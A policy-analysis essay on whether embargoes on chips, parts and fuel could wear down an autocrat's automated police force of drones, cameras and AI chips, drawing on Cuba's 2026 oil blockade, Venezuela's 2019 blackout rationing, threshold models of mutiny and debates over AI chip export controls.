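Cameras last longest, since they stay in one place and have few moving parts. Their recordings usually go onto hard disks, and at Backblaze, a storage company with hundreds of thousands of disks, roughly 1.5% fail each year. If the cameras themselves failed at 10% a year, which seems pessimistic for good equipment, about 61,000 of the model force's 100,000 cameras would still work after five years without replacements. The police could move these to the main squares and roads, so a ruler might be able to watch the capital long after most of his drones had stopped flying.

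### A simple model of a shrinking force

These cases can be compared with a simple model. Let N be the number of working machines and r the yearly loss rate, the share of working machines that fail for good. Let m be the inflow, the number of machines that the ruler adds each year through smuggling or local production. Then

change in N per year = m − rN

A large force loses many machines a year, so it shrinks quickly at first. As it gets smaller, it loses fewer, until the losses equal the inflow. This happens when rN = m, so the force settles at m/r machines. If it starts with N₀ machines, the number left after t years is

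N = m/r + (N₀ − m/r) × e^(−rt)

Here e is about 2.718, and the last term describes how the gap between the starting number and the final one closes.

Suppose r is 0.2 and m is 500 for the model force of 10,000 drones and robots. The force at first loses machines at a rate of 2,000 a year and gains 500. After five years it has about 5,260 left, and in the long run it tends towards 500/0.2 = 2,500. If the ruler needs 4,000 machines to stay in control, the embargo takes about eight years to bring the force below that number. If he can get 800 machines a year, the force never falls below 4,000, because it tends towards 800/0.2 = 4,000.

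The table gives the time until the force falls to 4,000 for other loss rates and inflows.

| Yearly loss rate | No inflow | 500 a year | 800 a year | Inflow that would keep 4,000 working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.2 years | never | never | 400 a year |
| 0.2 | 4.6 years | 8.0 years | never | 800 a year |
| 0.5 | 1.8 years | 2.2 years | 2.5 years | 2,000 a year |
| 1.0 | 11 months | 12 months | 13 months | 4,000 a year |

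A little smuggling can defeat the embargo completely if machines last long, but it delays its effect by only a few months if they wear out fast. The number of machines a ruler has to smuggle, shown in the last column, is 4,000 times the loss rate, so halving breakdowns also halves that number.

A loss rate of 0.2 is a reasonable guess for complicated machines that the ruler uses sparingly. Iran's F-14s declined by 14% to 17% a year even though repairs were returning some to service, so the loss rate before repairs must have been higher. Their later history also resembles the model. At a loss rate of 0.2, Iran could have kept a dozen F-14s flying by returning only two or three a year to service.

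Russian airliners wear out much more slowly. Russian airlines had to retire 58 aircraft in 2024 and had 1,138 left, according to Odessa Journal, which implies a loss of about 5% a year. At that rate, and with fewer than two new airliners a year, the fleet would take about 14 years to shrink by half. The 58 may include helicopters, in which case the fleet would last longer.

### What could make the force fail sooner or last longer

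The loss rate is fixed in the model, but in reality it depends on use. Suppose the model force has declined for five years to 5,260 machines when an uprising begins. Constant flying, crashes and sabotage raise the loss rate from 0.2 to 1.0. The force then falls below 4,000 in under four months, nearly three years earlier than it would have in peacetime. An embargo that seems to have achieved little for years could therefore matter a great deal in the months when the ruler most needs the machines.

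A ruler can try to avoid this by using the machines less in quiet years, as Iran did with its F-4s and F-5s. But the CIA warned in its 1980 memo that F-14s also developed faults from standing idle, especially in their electronics. A drone stored for four years may have a dead battery even if it has hardly flown.

Many machines can also fail at once. If a ruler buys 10,000 identical drones in one year, their batteries will wear out at about the same time, and a single missing part can put all of them out of service, as the engine problem nearly did to S7's newest jets. The force could then lose most of its drones within a year. Buying several models reduces this risk but leaves the ruler with fewer wrecks of each model to take parts from.

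Cannibalisation, by contrast, reduces losses. If the parts from every two broken machines are enough to repair one, the loss rate falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and with an inflow of 500 a year the force would settle at 5,000, more than the ruler needs. This can't last if the same part keeps failing, because the wrecks will have good frames but no good motors. Iran had reached roughly that point by 1984. The wrecks are best seen as a stock of parts that the ruler can use only once, though it may be large enough to last for years.

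Stockpiling before the embargo also helps, but doubling the stock adds only a few years. If the ruler starts with 20,000 machines and uses all of them, the force falls to 4,000 after about 12 years, four years later than if he had started with 10,000. If he instead stores the second 10,000 and they don't age, they can replace losses for almost seven years before the force begins to shrink. Batteries do age in storage, so the real gain would be between four and seven years unless he could buy new cells.

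Automated repair could change the result more than any of these. Iran was short of mechanics as well as parts, and some of its mechanics were disloyal. AI systems that diagnose faults, write replacement software and design parts for a 3D printer would let a few technicians do the work of many. Robots might eventually do the physical repairs, which would make the ruler less dependent on people who could refuse to work. But a repair robot cannot make a high-end chip or a new battery cell from scrap, and it needs spare parts of its own. Automation would lower the loss rate mainly for faults that now take skill and time to fix, so the ruler would still have to smuggle in the parts that nobody in the country can make.

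## Does cutting off energy disable the security forces?

Drones and chips can keep working for years under an embargo on parts, but they stop within hours without electricity. Cuba, which has received almost no oil by tanker since January 2026, is the closest thing to a real test of an energy cutoff. Its police are people rather than machines, but their vehicles need fuel, and the government has to decide every day who gets the remaining power.

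### How Cuba lost its oil

Cuba needs about 100,000 barrels of oil a day and produces about 40% of that, according to *Impact of the oil blockade on humanitarian needs* (2026), a briefing by ACAPS, a group that analyses humanitarian crises. In 2025, 61% of its oil imports came from Venezuela and 25% from Mexico. The Venezuelan shipments ended when US forces captured Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026. On 29 January, President Trump signed an order authorising tariffs on goods from any country that supplied Cuba with oil, and Mexico suspended its deliveries at about the same time. According to La Prensa Latina's *Díaz-Canel confirma que Cuba no ha recibido combustible desde diciembre* (2026), President Miguel Díaz-Canel confirmed a week later that no fuel had arrived since December. He revived the "zero option", a 1990s emergency plan of extreme rationing, cooking with charcoal and transport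 by animals.

Most people call the US oil embargo on Cuba a blockade. The word is legally imprecise, according to Just Security's *The United States-Cuba Oil Embargo and International Law*, because the United States has worked mainly through tariffs, sanctions and diplomatic pressure. Force plays an indirect part, since American action against ships linked to Venezuela, Iran and Russia frightens other shipowners, and Washington has kept the right to seize vessels.

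In late March, the United States let a Russian tanker dock in Cuba with 730,000 barrels of crude (Verfassungsblog, *Weaponizing Necessity*, 2026). That was enough to last Cuba seven to ten days. The country normally needs about eight fuel shipments a month, according to official figures (Xinhua, *Cuba rejects Rubio's claim that U.S. does not block oil shipments*, 2026). By mid-September, no tanker had arrived for more than five months. Some fuel still came in containers, a method that a deputy prime minister called "unsustainable" for an economy (Diario de Cuba, *Cuba 'está recibiendo combustible en contenedores' reconoce alto funcionario del régimen*, 2026).

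Washington also targeted the government's money with new sanctions on GAESA, a military-run conglomerate that controls an estimated 40% to 70% of the economy, according to the International Bar Association's *US presidency*. On 5 November it sanctioned two more Cubans, six more companies and two more ships, and exposed four sectors of the economy to sanctions, according to The Rio Times' *US Sanctions Cuban Oil Shippers, Two Ships* (2026).

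Apart from Russia's tanker, the most useful foreign help has been Chinese solar panels. New solar parks joined the grid in September, but they produce nothing in the evening, when Cubans use the most electricity.

### Ten months of blackouts

Cuba's whole national grid collapsed three times in March and eight times by mid-October (The Rio Times, *Cuba Energy Crisis Explained*, 2026). Between collapses, daily power cuts in April lasted 12 to 20 hours. At six in the morning on 24 September, Cuba had 837 megawatts (MW) available and needed 2,524 (Marquez, *Cuba Faces Intensified Blackouts*, 2026). For the evening of 26 October, the state electricity company expected to have 1,030 MW available against a demand of 2,900 (Rojas, *Electricity Supply in Cuba to Cover Less Than 36% of Peak Demand*, 2026). Another generating unit broke down on 23 November.

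Power cuts interrupt the water supply, because 87% of Cuba's 3,300 pumping stations run on the grid. By November, 3.5 million people were short of water and more than 100,000 were waiting for surgery, according to YAC News' *Cuba's hospitals ration care as U.S. widens sanctions* (2026). Hospitals failed to carry out about 96,400 operations in the first three months of the year, even though the government gave them priority for electricity.

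Transport services have also declined. In June, long-distance buses from Havana to the provincial capitals dropped to three days a week, according to El Toque's *Blackouts, Police and the Streets Heating Up in Cuba* (2026). *Cuba’s Airports Run Out of Jet Fuel* (Fonseca, 2026) reports that ten airports, including Havana's, had no jet fuel in late October.

ACAPS cites a count of about 100 protests in Cuba in March, the most since the count began in 2018. In the town of Morón, a crowd set fire to the local Communist Party office. In mid-May the energy minister admitted that the country had no diesel or fuel oil, and hundreds of people blocked roads in Havana on what Reuters reporters called the largest night of protest since the crisis began. Police were present but did not intervene, according to SOFX's *Cuba exhausts all fuel reserves as eastern grid collapses*.

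Cuba's government has made economic concessions but has not given up power. It approved a series of free-market reforms in June, but its talks with the United States had stalled by the end of that month, according to ABC News' *Cuban official says talks with the US are at a standstill* (2026). In August, Cuba's ambassador to the United Nations asked why the United States kept adding sanctions after Cuba had met its demands, according to AP's *Cuba says US sanctions are blocking its efforts to open the economy* (2026). Trump predicted early in the year that Cuba would soon "fall of its own volition", but Díaz-Canel was still president in late November, according to headlines beside Cubadebate's *México rechaza bloqueo de Estados Unidos contra Cuba* (2026).

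### Who caused the blackouts?

Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, blames Havana, saying in March that Cuba had "an economy that doesn't work" and a political system unable to fix it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's 'Maximum Pressure' Campaign on Cuba, Explained*. In June he told a Senate committee that the United States does not block oil shipments to Cuba. But in August he described American policy as leaving Cuba no "escape valves", a phrase that Cubadebate's *La coartada de la "válvula de escape"* (2026) understandably cites against him.

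Joy Gordon, a scholar who has long studied the sanctions on Iraq, calls the American account "simply false". In *Siege Warfare by Other Means* (2026), Gordon argues that the measures are so extreme that the Cuban government could have done little to reduce the damage. The United States blocked Cuba's fuel supply, drove out investors and trading partners, and made banks cut ties. In Commonweal, Gordon describes the fuel blockade as a form of siege warfare.

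The timing supports Gordon. Satellite images show that Cuba's night lights dimmed by only 6% between February 2025 and February 2026, then by another 35% in a single month. But the grid was already in very poor condition before the blockade. ACAPS cites a Swissinfo report from December 2025 that a lack of fuel and broken power stations had left two-thirds of the country without power.

In September, more than 1,200 MW of generating capacity stood idle for lack of fuel, according to *Cuban Government Boasts About Electrical Improvements Despite Over 1,200 MW Remaining Idle* (Dominguez, 2026). The electricity company was expecting an evening shortfall of 2,008 MW at the time, according to *Cuban Official Claims Power Outages Have "Significantly Decreased" Despite 2,000 MW Shortfall* (Aguilar, 2026). Enough fuel would therefore have closed about 60% of the gap. Old and broken plants presumably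 accounted for most of the rest.

Havana is not wholly to blame even for that part. Cuba's foreign minister says American pressure also stops foreign companies from selling parts for the power stations, according to Xinhua's *U.S. state secretary is lying in denying fuel blockade against Cuba* (2026). Gordon is right that the blockade turned a bad situation into a disaster, but goes too far in saying Cuba could have done almost nothing about it. The same blockade would have done less harm if the government had repaired more power stations and built solar parks earlier.

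### Do the police still have petrol?

Several reports describe police having fuel when civilians had none. CiberCuba's *Police receive fuel without restrictions in Santiago de Cuba* (2026) reports that in April an anonymous resident of the city sent a journalist photographs of about seven patrol cars filling up at a station where other drivers had waited for days. In May, Havana residents reported a heavy deployment of police cars the same week the minister said the diesel had run out.

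The most detailed account comes from the independent Cuban news site 14ymedio. In *La gasolinera "El Eficiente" surte de combustible al aparato represivo del régimen*, Hernández (2026) describes a petrol station one block from Villa Marista, State Security's detention centre in Havana. A reporter saw trucks that carry the special police brigades, State Security agents' motorcycles, and the vehicles of a state-owned security company refuel there. A neighbour complained that there was petrol for beatings but none for the lorries that should have brought drinking water to the area.

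Hernández argues that the petrol came from the United States. The US government lets private Cuban businesses buy American fuel but forbids sales to the state. By the end of July these businesses had imported petroleum products worth $156.8 million, including more than $61 million in July. A 25,000-litre tank of fuel costs about $50,000 to buy and import, or $2 a litre, so they must have brought in at least 78 million litres. That would meet the whole country's needs for only about five days, but 2,000 police vehicles using 20 litres a day each would need less than a fifth of it for a year.

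All these outlets are critical of the government, and they are more likely to photograph a patrol car at a pump than one parked for lack of petrol. Nobody has published fuel records for the police and army, or measured whether barracks and party offices kept their electricity. The evidence shows that the security forces could still move around the two largest cities, but not how much they had to cut back elsewhere. None of these accounts describes a unit that refused orders or could not reach a protest.

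### Who sat in the dark in Venezuela?

Much better data exist for the Venezuelan blackouts of 2019. A failure on the main transmission line cut power across the country for about a week in March, while the opposition was trying to force Maduro from office. In April the government published a rationing schedule that exempted some places. Morales-Arilla (2025), in *Autocrats in crisis mode*, examined whether politics influenced the exemptions.

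The study covers 1,076 parishes, Venezuela's smallest administrative units. Morales-Arilla used the loss of light in satellite images to measure how badly the first blackout hit each parish, and Hugo Chávez's share of the 2012 vote to measure political support. Parishes far from power stations are harder to supply whatever their politics, so the study compares parishes with similar connections to the grid. The main analysis leaves out Caracas because governments treat a capital differently.

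After adjusting for the grid, a parish where support for the government was one standard deviation above average was 8.2 percentage points more likely to escape rationing. This advantage disappears without the adjustment, so the result depends on how well the adjustment accounts for the grid's engineering.

The effect on places hit hard by the first blackout is more revealing. The table, calculated from the study's estimates, shows the effect of a blackout one standard deviation worse than average. Opposition and government areas are those where support for the government is one standard deviation below and above average.

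| Effect of a worse first blackout | Opposition areas | Average areas | Government areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of escaping rationing | −7.7 points | −4.3 points | −0.8 points |
| Light at night afterwards | −3.4% | −2.0% | −0.5% |
| Protests per municipality each week | +1.0 | +0.2 | −0.7 |
| Deaths from repression per municipality each month | +0.21 | +0.02 | −0.17 |

In opposition areas, worse blackouts led to more rationing, more protests and more killings by the security forces. The protests increased four to nine weeks after the blackouts, once rationing had begun. In government areas, worse blackouts made almost no difference to rationing or to the lights.

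The figures for protests are the least certain because the difference between the two kinds of area is barely statistically significant. An attempted uprising on 30 April may also have prompted some of the protests. The negative numbers in the last column are best read as "no increase" because the method assumes that effects change linearly with support.

Morales-Arilla explains the pattern with a model in which the government is certain to fall if supporters and opponents protest together. Supporters are angry only about the economy, while opponents also have political grievances, so supporters take less to satisfy. After a small shock, the ruler has enough resources to satisfy everyone. After a large one, the ruler does better by protecting supporters and repressing the rest. Chávez still governed as a democrat when floods struck the coastal state of Vargas in 1999, and the study found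 no such favouritism in the reconstruction plans.

The schedule favoured not only the army but also civilians who supported the government. The location of military barracks does not explain the result. An energy cutoff therefore gave Maduro a way to reward loyalty, as smuggled petrol did for Milošević in Yugoslavia.

No one can repeat the study in Cuba, because a one-party state has no election results that show where its opponents live. Protests in the spring were concentrated in eastern provinces such as Santiago de Cuba and Granma, where the cuts were longest. But a hurricane had damaged the same provinces in October 2025, so the longer cuts are not evidence of political punishment.

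### Ten megawatts for the model force

Police and soldiers use little electricity. An automated force might seem much easier to switch off, but the model force needs surprisingly little.

| Part of the force | Assumed use | Average power |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 AI chips | 1.4 kilowatts each | 7 MW |
| 100,000 cameras | 10 watts each | 1 MW |
| 10,000 drones and robots | 5 kilowatt-hours a day each | 2.1 MW |
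| Total | | 10.1 MW |

The figure for chips is about twice what an H100 draws by itself, to allow for the rest of the server and for cooling.

Cuba had between 837 and about 1,300 MW available on the days in September and October described above. The model force would have needed about 1% of that. A force ten times as large would have needed about 10%, which a government that already leaves most of the country without power could free up by cutting off a few more towns.

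The ruler would not need the national grid to power the chips and the charging stations. Between 2009 and 2011 the Venezuelan government installed 117 small local power plants with a total capacity of 1,295 MW, or about 11 MW each. A plant of that size could supply the entire model force.

Diesel generators could also power the model force. A good one produces about 4 kilowatt-hours per litre, so supplying 10.1 MW around the clock takes about 60,000 litres a day, which is 380 barrels, or 0.4% of what Cuba normally uses. At the Cuban import price of $2 a litre, the fuel would cost about $44 million a year. The fuel that private businesses bought from the United States in July would have run the model force for 16 months. A ruler who expected a blockade could store a year's supply in one tank 40 metres wide and 18 metres high, although an enemy could easily find and bomb it.

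Solar power takes more preparation but no fuel. In the Caribbean, panels produce on average about a fifth of their maximum output, so the force would need about 50 MW of them, as much as two or three of Cuba's new solar parks. It would also need roughly 40 shipping containers of batteries for the night and some generators for cloudy weeks. China makes most of the panels and batteries and has so far been willing to send panels to Cuba.

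A ruler could also reduce the demand for electricity. If police analysed only half the camera streams and switched off the chips that run language models, the chips would need less than 2 MW instead of 7 MW.

### Where an energy cutoff could still work

Training the most advanced AI models takes far more electricity than policing. The 50,000 chips that Meituan used for one model would draw 70 MW at 1.4 kW each, or about 7% of the power Cuba had available in October. Half a million chips would draw 700 MW, more than two-thirds of Cuba's available power. A ruler could not hide such a cluster or run it on a few generators, so an energy cutoff could stop a small country from developing leading models, but not from using models that others had trained.

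Heavy vehicles are another weak point, though mainly for an army of human soldiers. A thousand lorries each driving 100 km a day use about 30,000 litres of diesel daily, half as much as the entire model force. Tanks and aircraft use much more. A blockade could therefore stop an army from moving large numbers of troops across the country, while small electric drones and patrol motorcycles could still operate in the capital. A ruler who has replaced soldiers with machines may need less fuel than before.

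The 1 MW for cameras is harder to supply than the 7 MW for chips because the cameras are in 100,000 places. Most draw power from the same lines as the surrounding houses and send pictures over the same networks as phone calls. ACAPS reports that the Cuban blackouts disrupted mobile and internet services. When a district loses power, the police may be unable to watch it as soon as the batteries in its cameras and phone masts run down, and dark streets also make the pictures worse.

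The ruler could keep the power on in the districts he most wants to watch, but everyone living there would have light too, whether or not they supported him. Or he could give each camera its own solar panel and battery, which would take months and, at a guess of $200 per camera, cost $20 million. The phone network would need similar equipment. A sudden cutoff would blind much of the force for a time, and protesters would have their best chance in the first days, though they would also have to organise without phones.

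The largest effect may be financial. For an oil exporter such as Iran, a blockade stops the income that pays for chips, drones and technicians, even if the country has plenty of fuel. Cuba exports little oil, but it has lost most of its tourists. Tourism used to provide about 10% of national income, much of it in foreign currency, and GAESA owns many of the hotels. Airlines from Canada, China, France and Russia stopped flying there after fuel ran short. The model force's diesel would cost $44 million a year, which is less than an oil exporter's income for one day in normal times. A government in Cuba's position could still find that much, but it would have much more trouble paying for the next generation of machines.

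## Would an embargo on machines bite harder than pressure on people?

Pressure on soldiers and police can fail for years and then succeed in a day, as it did in Belgrade in 2000. Machines usually fail more slowly. Iran, for example, gradually lost the use of most of its F-14s over several years.

### How an army can collapse in a day

The best-known model of such collapses comes from sociology. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) looks at choices such as joining a riot, where each person's risk depends on how many others join. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must join before that person will.

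Granovetter's example of a crowd of 100 people in a square works just as well with soldiers. Suppose 100 soldiers have orders to shoot at protesters. One will refuse whatever the others do, so his threshold is 0. Another will refuse once one comrade has, another once two have, and so on up to the most loyal, who refuses only after the other 99. Each refusal leads to the next, and soon all 100 have refused.

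If one soldier's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first soldier still refuses, but nobody is willing to be second, so the other 99 obey. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51, so an officer who interviewed every soldier in both units would find them equally loyal.

In general, let r(t) be the share of the group that has refused by time t, and F(r) the share whose threshold is r or lower. Then

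r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the refusals stop spreading where F(r) = r. Granovetter also considers groups whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation is 12, the refusals stop at about 4 people in 100. If it is 13, they spread to nearly everyone. The average soldier is equally loyal in both groups, but the second has a few more who are willing to go first.

The economist Timur Kuran uses a similar idea for revolutions. According to Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, people who dislike their government hide it as long as the opposition looks weak. In the model, a person openly backs the opposition when

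O(S) + H(x) > G(1 − S) + H(1 − x)

Here S is the share of the public that a person expects to back the opposition, and x, from 0 to 1, is how strongly that person privately prefers the opposition. O and G are the rewards for openly siding with the opposition or the government, and H is the comfort of being honest. As S rises, O grows and G shrinks, so people with weaker objections to the government begin to switch to the opposition.

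This would explain why experts miss revolutions. In September 1977, a CIA study found the Shah of Iran's position very secure, 16 months before he fled. As late as December 1978, aides to the Shah's exiled opponent, Ruhollah Khomeini, were looking for a country that would take him in when his French visa expired.

Granovetter wrote about riots and strikes, and Kuran mainly about civilians, so the claim that sanctions work this way on soldiers is an inference. If they do, the size of a pay cut doesn't reliably predict its effect. In the unit where only one soldier refuses, a missed wage that lowers one threshold from 2 to 1 causes a complete mutiny, while a pay cut that lowers the thresholds of the 30 most loyal soldiers in the same unit by 20 each has no effect. The ruler can also prevent the mutiny by arresting the soldier with a threshold of 0, if informers find him.

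The theory is hard to test because nobody can measure how many comrades would have to refuse orders before a given soldier in a foreign army did too. Iran's Revolutionary Guards may be loyal, or a single refusal may be enough to make them collapse, and the absence of a confirmed mutiny is consistent with both. The model also assumes that soldiers see what their comrades do, but a commander often decides for a whole unit, as the head of Serbia's special police did.

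### Do machines have a tipping point?

One drone breaking doesn't make another more likely to break, so in the depletion model the force shrinks gradually and the ruler can see it happening. Unlike loyal soldiers, working drones can be counted, so he can plan for a shortage.

Shared weaknesses are the exception. Batteries of the same age wear out together, and a lost network or a software fault can stop thousands of machines at once. A supplier could also build in such a weakness deliberately. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, with export controls and security features in their firmware, the basic software that runs a chip. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that new chips should work only if they can prove their location. If the model force's 5,000 chips had such a lock, a government that controlled the lock could stop them all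 on the same day.

Checks on exported chips may be among the first uses of this technology, according to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), because a country can use them for its own export controls even if other countries don't trust the mechanism. But most chips already in use have no such lock, and a ruler who expected an embargo would buy older or Chinese ones. A government could also use the lock to switch off a newspaper's chips, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that authoritarian governments could abuse central control over computing.

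An automated force would still include some people with thresholds. If the roughly 2,000 operators in the model force all refused, most of its drones would stay on the ground.

Protesters also have thresholds, the number of others who must join before they will, and machines may raise them. In Granovetter's account, joining a riot becomes safer as it grows because the police can't arrest everyone. Face recognition weakens that protection because the police can identify people afterwards and visit them one by one, as they did in China in 2022. If an embargo left enough cameras and drones broken, large crowds would again protect the people in them. The machines could then decline slowly until an uprising suddenly broke out, although no study has tested this.

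### Promises, fear and spare parts

The best reason to think that an embargo on machines would hurt a ruler more than pressure on people is that a ruler who is short of money can still keep people working. He can promise back pay, print money, appeal to their faith or threaten deserters with prison, but none of these methods can charge a battery or replace a missing motor.

However, a broken machine hurts a ruler less than a disloyal soldier does. If 1,000 of his 10,000 soldiers change sides, he has 9,000 left, faces 1,000 armed opponents and has to wonder who will be next. If 1,000 of his 10,000 drones break, he also has 9,000 left, but the crowd he faces is still unarmed. Nor do the drones need to be modern, since one bought in 2026 would probably be useless against a foreign army in 2036 but would still be as dangerous to protesters as when it was new.

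An embargo can disable a ruler's forces without a mutiny, as its supporters can point out, but citizens or members of the elite still have to challenge the ruler to remove him. Broken machines can take the place of disobedient soldiers, but if nobody challenges him, a ruler can stay in office for years after all his drones have failed.

### How much computing does repression take?

Advanced chips look like an ideal target for an embargo. O'Keefe (*Chips for Peace*, 2024) reports that the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain, and that TSMC alone makes 90% of advanced AI chips. CNAS (2026) finds that demand is outpacing production and that new factories take years to build, which gives the United States more leverage.

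A chip shortage hurts large buyers most. Smugglers brought more than 5,000 chips a week into China in 2025, and a ruler who needs only 5,000 in total can outbid most customers. The embargo would be much more effective if repression required as much computing as a leading AI company uses.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagines an AI that reads all electronic communications, and perhaps listens to all conversations, to find disloyalty before it spreads. A rough calculation suggests that even this might not need many chips. If 10 million people each speak 16,000 words a day, they produce about 1.9 million words a second. Assuming one chip can read 2,000 words a second, about 900 chips could read everything. Turning speech into text and studying suspicious passages more closely would take more chips, but the model force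 has 5,000. Recording all those conversations would probably be harder than analysing them.

The supply of good models may matter more than the supply of chips. A ruler can download strong Chinese models for free today, but Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, observes that Chinese companies seem to be moving towards keeping their best models to themselves. If replacing soldiers and police with machines required a model that nobody gives away, a ruler would have to train, rent or steal one. Training one takes tens of thousands of chips, and export controls have an effect at that scale. If free models stay only months behind the best ones, chip controls can delay him by about that long at most.

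### A smaller payroll, but in foreign money

Automation could also help a ruler survive on less oil money, because there would be fewer people to pay. AI brings "a dramatic reduction in the cost and labor required to sustain surveillance at scale", according to *From Democracies to Autocracies*.

Whether he could depends on the kind of money. This section compares the model force with 20,000 police officers who earn $400 a month. All prices and wages are invented, except the usual $40,000 price of a chip.

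| Yearly cost | 20,000 officers | Model force, normal prices | Model force, parts at four times the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages, in local money | $96 million | $36 million | $36 million |
| 2,000 replacement drones and robots | none | $20 million | $80 million |
| 450 replacement chips | none | $18 million | $72 million |
| Total | $96 million | $74 million | $188 million |

The wages in the last two columns pay for 3,000 operators and technicians at $1,000 a month. In normal times the machines are cheaper than the officers. If an embargo quadruples the price of parts, as happened with some of Russia's purchases from China, the machines cost twice as much. More importantly, a government can print money to pay its police, as Iran can for its Guards, but foreign suppliers of motors and chips want dollars or yuan.

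The smaller payroll therefore protects only a ruler who still earns foreign money. In the spring, $152 million for machines and chips was little more than a day's revenue from Iran's oil exports, so an oil state could easily afford them unless a blockade had stopped its exports. The two measures would then reinforce each other, because the embargo raises the price of parts and the blockade takes away the money to buy them.

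### Who proposes chip limits as a check on dictatorship?

Ciel Qi made an early version of the argument before May 2024 in *AI Favors Autocracy, But Democracies Can Still Fight Back*. Qi recommends that democracies cripple some of autocracies' AI capabilities, and considers chips their weakest point.

Anthropic makes the argument most directly in a 2026 policy paper, where it says that the need for "human enforcers" has always limited authoritarian rule and that powerful AI may remove this limit. Anthropic wants the United States to stop chip smuggling, close off foreign data centres to Chinese companies, and tighten controls on chipmaking machines and their maintenance. It also wants to stop distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a competitor's model. It thinks these measures could put American models 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028. Amodei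 calls chips and chipmaking tools "the single greatest bottleneck to powerful AI" and would not sell either to China.

Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies, so it would profit from these policies, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. The policy paper is mainly about keeping China from taking the lead in AI, while Amodei's essay covers many risks of AI and treats chip controls as one defence among several. Neither estimates how many chips repression requires, so the claim that Chinese police would repress less if Chinese companies had weaker models is a further inference. China's 600 million surveillance cameras are evidence against it, since most of what they do works well on old chips. Applying the argument to a small dictatorship requires another inference.

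Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, criticized the paper in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (ChinAI, 2026). Ding takes AI surveillance seriously but thinks it is "a big leap" from China keeping pace in AI to entrenched repression around the world. He sees this as the reverse of an earlier mistake, the expectation that the internet would make countries democratic. His warning is fair for countries that merely buy Chinese technology, but less convincing for a ruler who already wants to repress and lacks only the staff.

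Others doubt that chip controls can do what Anthropic wants even in China. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on chips and hardware alone will not prevent China from developing advanced AI. An article in Lawfare notes that the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed during three years of tighter controls. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, Chinese models with downloadable weights grew from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026. Traffic is a weak measure of quality, though, because people also choose these models for their price. Anthropic blames the narrow gap on poor enforcement, citing smuggling, rented chips and distillation. If that is right, better enforcement might slow China's AI companies, but a police force needs so few chips that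 even much better enforcement could miss them.

Several other proposals would limit access to chips for different reasons. *Superintelligence Strategy* aims to keep chips from rogue actors, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would use limits as a "pause button" for AI development. O'Keefe would cut states off from chips and cloud computing if they refused to regulate dangerous AI. States that complied would share in the benefits, possibly including computing capacity of their own. O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies could join. If dictatorships could join, a ruler who followed the safety rules might receive the computers he needed to watch his citizens.

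### Three kinds of target

How much an embargo can do depends on what the target makes for itself. The table gives rough judgements for three kinds of state.

| Target | What outsiders could withhold | Who could still supply it | Probable effect on its automated police |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small state that imports its machines | Chips, motors, batteries, cameras, technicians | China, smugglers | Large if China takes part, otherwise mainly higher prices |
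| A large state that makes some of its own chips | The best chips, advanced memory, chipmaking machines | Its own factories, smugglers, foreign data centres | Small, though its most advanced AI may fall behind |
| A state that leads in both AI and robotics | Some minerals and chipmaking machines | Its own factories and stocks | Almost none for years |

Small importers are the most vulnerable to an embargo, but they are also the easiest for a rival power to supply. Anthropic expects that China could export its older chips to poorer countries if Chinese companies had access to American ones. A strict embargo on China might therefore leave it with fewer chips to spare. But Huawei makes enough chips in two days to supply the model force, so China would have to be very short of them before it refused a friendly ruler.

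A small state may also have thousands of foreign-owned chips on its territory already. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, compared ten countries as sites for AI data centres and ranked the United Arab Emirates, a group of monarchies, first. They report that one data centre in Texas ran an estimated 100,000 Nvidia chips on a little over 200 megawatts. A site half that size would hold ten times as many chips as the model force. Amodei suggests that undemocratic governments could seize such data centres, though he worries more about China. The owners could withdraw their engineers and stop sending parts, but most of the chips would probably keep working for years, so a remote lock would be most useful in this case.

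China is the main example of the second kind of state. It makes its own cameras, drones, motors and batteries, and its police already have their surveillance system. Outsiders can make its best AI more expensive and perhaps delay it, but they have much less influence over how it controls its streets.

No country fully belongs to the third kind yet. The United States comes closest, but it depends on Taiwan for chips, the Netherlands for chipmaking machines and China for magnets and batteries. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that not even the United States can build the world's AI infrastructure alone. In principle, its suppliers could embargo an American government that turned automated forces on its own citizens. But they would risk American retaliation, and several would risk losing American military protection. The chips already in American data centres would also keep running.

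People inside such a state would have to stop its ruler. After China, Amodei worries most about democracies competitive in AI, because their governments might get around the usual safeguards when so few people are needed to operate the tools. He proposes more direct oversight of autonomous weapons, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive. That oversight again depends on human cooperation, from judges, legislators and engineers, and it has to be in place before the weapons are.

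### Acting before the force exists

An embargo works best on a ruler who has not yet bought the machines, but there is little evidence against him then. He may have ordered some cameras and a few hundred drones, as many elected governments do, and he can say they are for traffic and crime. Using them on a crowd would be stronger evidence, but by then he already has them.

The United States blacklisted the surveillance camera makers Hikvision and Dahua when the surveillance system in Xinjiang was already running, which is why the evidence against them was strong.

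Advocates of AI safety have faced the same difficulty. In a later essay, Amodei explains that it was hard to design the right policies before AI's radical effects had arrived, so many advocates supported measures that kept options open, including export controls. *The Closing Window* argues for acting soon because governments may no longer be able to find AI chips once many small buyers own them. It recommends that states record existing stocks, limit direct sales to small buyers and let customers use chips remotely in large data centres. Remote use would also help against dictators if the data centre is outside their country, because a ruler who only rents computing can lose it within minutes.

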